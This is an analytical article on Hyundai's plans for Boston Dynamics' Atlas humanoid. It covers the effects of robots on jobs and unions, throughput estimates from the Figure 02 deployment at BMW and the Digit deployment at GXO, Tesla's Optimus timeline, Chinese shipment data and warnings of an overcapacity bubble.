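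A shortage of workers is a less convincing reason, at least in South Korea. In 2020, 30 percent of Hyundai's production staff were due to retire within about five years, according to Woo's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Dongchaeimong*. The union wanted the company to replace them, and management refused. Hyundai's factory jobs are well paid and much sought after, so the company could probably fill many more.

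Robots will create some work. By the earlier estimate, one person could look after about 24 robots if they succeed at parts sequencing 99 percent of the time, so 25,000 robots would need roughly 2,100 people over two shifts. If one technician can maintain 50 robots, that adds another 1,000. The robots could replace far more jobs than this, and Hyundai may not choose to train a 55-year-old parts handler to repair actuators.

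### What earlier robots did to employment

The best-known estimate comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020) they compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. In simplified form, they measured each area's exposure to robots as

E = Σ sᵢ × (ΔRᵢ / Lᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of the area's workers in industry i at the start, ΔRᵢ is the number of robots the industry added, and Lᵢ is the number of people it employed. An area with many car workers therefore has high exposure. A struggling industry might buy robots because it is already cutting costs, which would make robots look more harmful than they are. To avoid this, the economists used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe.

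Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs, after accounting for gains elsewhere in the economy.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, used a similar method for Germany from 1994 to 2014 and found a different result. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Existing factory workers were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to other work at the same company. The decline in manufacturing jobs came entirely from fewer openings for young people. Workers' share of total income also fell.

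Individual companies can add jobs even if their industry loses them. *Robots and Firms* (2021), a study of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 by Michael Koch and colleagues, found that companies that bought robots grew and hired more people, while competitors without robots shrank. Hyundai could therefore keep its own workforce and still reduce employment at other carmakers.

The August deal suggests that Hyundai will follow the German pattern. About 6 percent of its production workers were due to retire each year in the early 2020s. If between 3 and 6 percent of the union's members retire each year in 2027 and 2028, the union will lose between 2,400 and 4,800 people over the two years and gain 500. Some will return on the fixed-term contracts that Hyundai offers to retired workers, but the permanent workforce could shrink considerably without dismissals.

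A smaller union is also weaker. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Hyundai Motor's Labor Union Be Able to Strike* asks whether the union will still have the power to strike in ten years. South Korean law forbids employers to bring in outside workers during a strike, but the ban probably does not cover robots. The threat to the union's power is small for now, because Atlas can sort roof racks but can't build a car, and the 2026 strike stopped production of tens of thousands of cars. The threat will become more serious if Atlas learns assembly.

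These studies may not predict the effects of humanoids well. The robots in them were mostly fixed arms that welded, painted or lifted in one place, and each needed its own engineering and usually a fence. These limits slowed the robots' spread and left workers with jobs that required walking, reaching and handling varied parts. Hyundai wants Atlas to do those jobs, so workers it replaces may find fewer similar jobs to move to.

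The effect could also be smaller. One welding robot could eliminate several jobs partly because it is much faster than a person, while Atlas may well be slower. Because the machines' abilities differ so much, multiplying 25,000 robots by 3.3 jobs per robot to get 82,500 lost jobs reveals very little about Atlas's likely effect.

### How many jobs 25,000 robots could replace

It is better to start from the work that the robots could do. The number of full-time jobs' worth of work is

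J = N × s × v

where N is the number of robots, and s (shifts a day) and v (output compared with a person's) are the same as in the payback formula. For 25,000 robots this gives:

| Output compared with a person | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7,500 | 15,000 | 22,500 |
| 50% | 12,500 | 25,000 | 37,500 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 100% | 25,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 |

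The union's comparison of one robot with three workers corresponds to the bottom right corner. Hyundai's Korean plants run two shifts, so even an Atlas as fast as a person would do the work of only two people, and at half that speed it would do the work of one. The people who look after the robots reduce the saving further, and would cancel it out if Atlas worked at half speed with 90 percent success in parts sequencing.

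One job can also involve several tasks. Someone who sequences parts may check them for damage, clear away packaging and cover for a colleague as well. If Atlas takes over 60 percent of the work in five such jobs, two people could in theory do the rest. But the plant may need three or four if the remaining tasks are far apart or come up at the same time.

The Hyundai and Kia unions together have roughly 66,000 members in South Korea, including some who don't work in production. Work equal to 25,000 jobs is about 38 percent of that total, though many of the robots will go to plants in other countries. In the extreme case that Hyundai put all of them into Korean plants over five years, robots working at half speed for two shifts would take on another 5,000 jobs' worth of work each year, while 2,000 to 4,000 members would retire. Retirements alone would not offset the work taken on by robots,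 so Hyundai would have to sell more cars, find other work for people or dismiss some of them.

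## Humanoid robots already at work elsewhere

Other companies' humanoids have already done some of the work that Hyundai plans for Atlas, in a car plant and a warehouse whose owners had no stake in making the robots look good. The makers have published how many parts and boxes the robots moved, which is enough for a rough estimate of speed, but not how often people had to help.

### Eleven months in a BMW plant

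The closest comparison with the Metaplant is BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In 2024, BMW Group spent several weeks testing a humanoid in production there for the first time. The robot was Figure 02, made by the Californian start-up Figure AI. A longer deployment followed, and Figure published the results in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*.

Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put them on a fixture, a frame that holds the parts while conventional robot arms weld them together. It had about two seconds to place each part to within 5 millimetres. Over 11 months, the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running time. Figure says they helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars, which works out to about three parts per car.

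The totals work out to 72 parts an hour. BMW's line required three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour, a pace a person at the same station would have to match. Figure 02 therefore averaged about 56 percent of that pace. This may understate the robot's speed, because the running time could include periods when the line stood still and a person would have waited too. But the running time probably leaves out the time engineers spent repairing the robot.

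BMW used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). They worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks for a single robot. That matches Figure's "six months of daily runtime" and suggests that one robot usually worked while the other was a spare or under repair. At 56 percent of a person's speed, a $135,000 robot would pay for itself in about two and a half years on the earlier assumptions, or about five years if every working robot needed a spare.

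In late 2024, Figure released a video of the robot making up to 1,000 placements a day (BimmerLife, 2024). Over the whole deployment, it averaged about 720 per shift. The engineers had still made great progress by the time of the video, since they had needed to cut four minutes from the robot's cycle to reach production speed. An early Atlas that works slowly at one station could improve a good deal in the same way.

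Figure measured reliability but published only its targets. It wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles, and never to need a person to pause or reset it during a shift. At about 240 cycles a shift, a 99 percent success rate still means two or three failures, so the robot could meet both targets only if it corrected nearly all of its own mistakes.

The forearm failed more often than any other part. It had to fit three degrees of freedom, a circuit board and moving cables into a small, hot space. Figure removed the board and the cables from its next model, Figure 03, much as Boston Dynamics removed the cables that crossed Atlas's joints. The robots also took roughly 13 steps for each part they loaded. Atlas can avoid some of this kind of walking by turning at the waist.

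BMW confirmed the totals in 2026, according to 虎嗅网, although it gave the length of the trial as ten months. Because a customer confirmed them, these are the best figures available for any humanoid in a car plant. Figure withdrew the robots when it retired the whole Figure 02 fleet.

### A hundred thousand totes

Agility Robotics' Digit has worked for longer, in a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO handles clothing for the brand Spanx. Agility and GXO signed a multi-year contract on 27 June 2024 (Crowe, 2024, *Agility Robotics’ Digit humanoid lands first official job*). GXO pays for the robots as a service instead of buying them. Peggy Johnson, then Agility's chief executive, said the deal made Agility the first company with humanoids earning revenue at a customer's site.

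Digit lifts totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods, from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. It has also stacked totes on the floor. By 20 November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 totes, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025).

Agility did not say how many hours this took or how many robots did the work. Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics* mentions only a "small fleet". There were about 360 working days between the contract and the announcement, so the fleet moved about 280 totes a day. If it worked one eight-hour shift a day, the robots together moved about 35 totes an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

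Assuming 15 seconds per tote, a person would move 240 an hour and finish all 100,000 in about ten weeks. Digit was probably faster while running than this comparison implies, because the fleet may have worked only part of each day. However, Transport Topics' *GXO Logistics Testing Humanoid Robot at Georgia Facility*, an account of the earlier trial, described it as a little slow at grabbing the clothing and putting it on the conveyor.

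Digit's record is therefore better evidence of commercial interest than of speed. GXO, an outside company, was paying for the humanoids in 2024, and they were still working 17 months later. But GXO had signed up for several years, so its continued use of the robots doesn't prove that they saved it money.

NVIDIA, which supplies Agility's simulation software, also lists the German car-parts maker Schaeffler as a user of Digit. Schaeffler invested in Agility in 2024, so it is a less independent customer than GXO, though much more independent of Agility than Hyundai is of Boston Dynamics.

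### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla's plan resembles Hyundai's more closely. The carmaker makes its own humanoid, Optimus, and wants to use it in its own factories before selling it to others. Its targets have slipped repeatedly.

In July 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that useful robots would be working inside the company in 2025, and hoped to make them in volume for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 that year. The research firm Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026). By January 2026, Musk had admitted that none of the robots was doing useful work, according to Electrek.

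In October 2025 Musk promised to show the third version of Optimus in February or March 2026 and to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in May 2026 and gave their space in Fremont, California, to Optimus. By then the company was promising only to start production and no longer said how many robots it would make.

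*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by the technology publication The Information that Tesla's output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. At 300 a week, Tesla would have built about 5,000 more by early December. Boston Dynamics' stated rate in October was one Atlas a day.

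The robots did very little factory work, however. Tesla used most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories performed specific tasks that engineers had programmed, in closely supervised areas. The same report described fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers who could not maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla does not intend to sell this version, because the commercial one has to meet stricter durability standards.

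On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that production had begun in Fremont and that its first production-quality robots had left the line. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the company gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's outside customers should get their first Optimus robots around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to improve the AI and the hands and make sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. In early December, Musk again said that useful robots would arrive at scale in the last quarter of 2027, but he still didn't say how many, according to *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026).

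Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. If a humanoid needs the experience of thousands of robots to become useful, Hyundai's much smaller training centre, RMAC, can't supply it. Hyundai is betting that a narrow first job needs far less. Figure's results at BMW support that bet, since a very small number of robots learned to load sheet metal on a working line. Musk wants a robot that can do almost anything, but according to AllMind's transcript of Tesla's July call, he told investors that no humanoid, including Tesla's, can yet do generalised tasks.

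### Chinese makers sell thousands

Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids. The two largest makers are AgiBot, based in Shanghai, and Unitree, which began with four-legged robots. UBTech is smaller but sells more to factories.

Research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots there are, probably because they define a humanoid differently. For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000 worldwide, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts the number above 18,000.

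Figures for individual makers also vary. Omdia put the year's totals at 5,168 robots for AgiBot, 4,200 for Unitree and 1,000 for UBTech, according to BTW Media. CGTN (2026) reported that Unitree itself announced more than 5,500, which would put it ahead of AgiBot.

Shipments then rose quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 of them, Unitree more than 7,000 and UBTech about 1,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000 but attributed only about 5,000 to Unitree. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) points out that this is more than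 the Western estimates for the whole world.

Most of these robots work outside factories. IDC found that more than 85 percent of the 2025 shipments went to performances, education, data collection and guiding visitors. In the first half of 2026, about 69 percent went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13 percent and warehouses at 5 percent.

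Even 18 percent of 22,000 is about 4,000 robots in six months, far more than Boston Dynamics could have built. But a shipment means only that a robot reached a customer. The manufacturing total includes robots that factories bought to test, whether or not they proved useful.

AgiBot provides the clearest examples of industrial use. Groups of its G2 robots work on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts. The G2 has wheels instead of legs, so it avoids the risk of falling that makes Atlas hard to use near people. In March, Galbot, a smaller maker of wheeled humanoids, announced a successful test on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. UBTech sells mainly to car and electronics plants and has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S robots to 5,000. It had delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds by June,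 so it would have to ship at least 4,000 more in six months to meet that target.

Koetsier reports that the average price of a humanoid robot also fell in a year, from about $37,000 to just under $30,000. Industry estimates put the cost of making an Atlas at about $30,000 after 50,000 units. Small models lower the average price a great deal. Unitree's G1, launched at $16,000 in 2024, is about the height of a child and can hold only two or three kilograms in each hand, so it suits a university laboratory much better than a car plant.

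The table compares what the robots have done. The hourly rates are calculated from the totals, and Digit's assumes one shift a day.

| Robot | Site and task | Period | Robots | Output | Human help | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, South Carolina: loading sheet metal for welding | 11 months, 1,250 hours | 2 | Over 90,000 parts, 72 an hour | Target of none; result not given | Figure, confirmed by BMW |
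| Digit | GXO, Georgia: moving totes | June 2024 to November 2025 | "Small fleet" | Over 100,000 totes, about 35 an hour for the fleet | Not given | Agility Robotics |
| Optimus | Tesla's factories: data collection and a few programmed tasks | 2026 | Several hundred built a week in August | Not given | Close supervision | Lambert |
| AgiBot G2 | Longcheer and Joyson: electronics and car-parts lines | First half of 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Counterpoint Research |
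| UBTech Walker S | Car and electronics plants | First half of 2026 | About 1,000 shipped, all models | Not given | Not given | Counterpoint Research |
| Unitree G1 | Mainly research and education | First half of 2026 | 5,000 to 7,000 shipped, all models | No factory work given | Not given | Counterpoint Research, IDC |
| Atlas | Metaplant and RMAC: practising parts sequencing | Since October 2025 | Not given | Not given | Remote control in training | CBS News, Boston Dynamics |

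### Where Boston Dynamics stands

Boston Dynamics' oldest advantage, its skill in balance and movement, matters less than it used to. Unitree's robots now run fast, box, and recover from blows, and in 虎嗅网's view Chinese makers are quickly closing the gap. IDC's account of the humanoid half marathon in Beijing in April 2026 supports this. More than 100 teams took part, and some robots ran faster than people. The winner was Honor, a company best known for its phones, which suggests that running is no longer a rare skill.

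Atlas may still have an advantage in carrying heavy things. Its sustained limit of 30 kilograms is nearly twice the 16 or so that Digit could carry when it started at GXO, and about ten times what a G1 can hold in one hand. This matters in a car plant, where many parts are too heavy for the cheaper robots. But the BMW job needed accuracy and speed more than strength, as do many other jobs on a car line.

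By the earlier payback calculation, a $30,000 humanoid that can lift the part can work at less than half the speed of a $135,000 Atlas and still be the better purchase. Boston Dynamics therefore needs jobs that its rivals' robots can't do, or an Atlas that breaks down much less often.

Hyundai's ability to make parts should help reduce Atlas's cost, but some rivals have similar advantages. Tesla makes many of Optimus's parts itself because, as Musk told investors, no supply chain existed for them. Chinese makers can buy motors, gears and batteries from a large local industry, which also lets them change a design quickly. Hyundai Mobis gives Boston Dynamics an advantage over Figure and Agility, but probably only helps it keep up with Tesla and the Chinese makers.

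Hyundai's promise to buy Atlas is a rarer advantage, because BMW and GXO were free to stop using their robots after a poor start. But the promise also removes useful pressure to perform. Figure's robots had to meet BMW's fixed 84-second cycle, and anyone can calculate their hourly output from the published total. Hyundai could put the same pressure on itself by publishing Atlas's parts per hour from the first day of regular work.

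If Boston Dynamics' Atlas starts regular work in 2028, it will be about three years behind Figure 02 at BMW and four behind Digit at GXO. So far, though, no company has secured its customers by starting early. GXO, the first company to pay for Digit, is also a partner of Apptronik, a rival American humanoid maker, according to 虎嗅网. Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla, despite Musk's claim that nobody is close. Lambert seems right about the quality of the robots, although Tesla has built far more.

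### Warnings of overcapacity

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. It counted more than 150 makers and worried that very similar products would flood the market and squeeze out research. Chinese companies released more than 330 humanoid models that year, according to a deputy industry minister quoted by CGTN. In May 2026, World Internet Conference (2026) cited Jiang Han, an analyst at the consultancy Pangoal, as cautioning that large announced deliveries did not yet mean the robots were being put to productive work.

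Some of the demand for humanoids comes from government centres and robot makers, which buy or build them to produce training data for other humanoids. Tesla's academy would add at least 10,000 more robots. This demand can't support the industry for long, because nobody will keep paying for training data unless the robots eventually earn money doing something else.

The planned factories are also very large. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030. Tesla's Fremont line alone could supply all of them at its full design capacity of a million a year, and Tesla wants a second line in Texas to make 10 million a year. Hyundai's planned 30,000 a year is modest by comparison, at 4 percent of IDC's forecast. Planned capacity can far exceed orders. Agility, for example, announced a factory that could eventually make 10,000 robots a year when its best-known customer was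 still testing Digit.

Defenders of the industry answer that demand is growing and shifting towards useful work. IDC's forecast for 2030 was only 510,000 in April. The share of robots going to laboratories, classrooms and stages has already fallen by almost 15 percentage points in a year, and Counterpoint expects service and industrial jobs to become the main sources of growth within five years.

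Unitree is the best counterexample to talk of a bubble. Its 2025 revenue was nearly 1.7 billion yuan (roughly $240 million), about three times Boston Dynamics' recent yearly average, according to *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Counterpoint describes Unitree as consistently profitable, and it listed in Shanghai in 2026, while Boston Dynamics' own listing has been repeatedly delayed. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Xinhua that Unitree's listing would move the industry past hype and test whether it can make a profit. However, Unitree earns much of its money from robot dogs and from humanoids for researchers, so its success doesn't show that factories need hundreds of thousands of humanoids.

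A glut would at first hurt Boston Dynamics less than most makers, since a price war elsewhere would not cancel Hyundai's orders, but it would make those orders harder to justify. If a $30,000 robot from another company could sort roof racks, Hyundai Motor's shareholders would ask why their plants were paying several times as much for Atlas. Hyundai can limit the risk by equipping its robot factory in stages and adding capacity only as outside customers place repeat orders.
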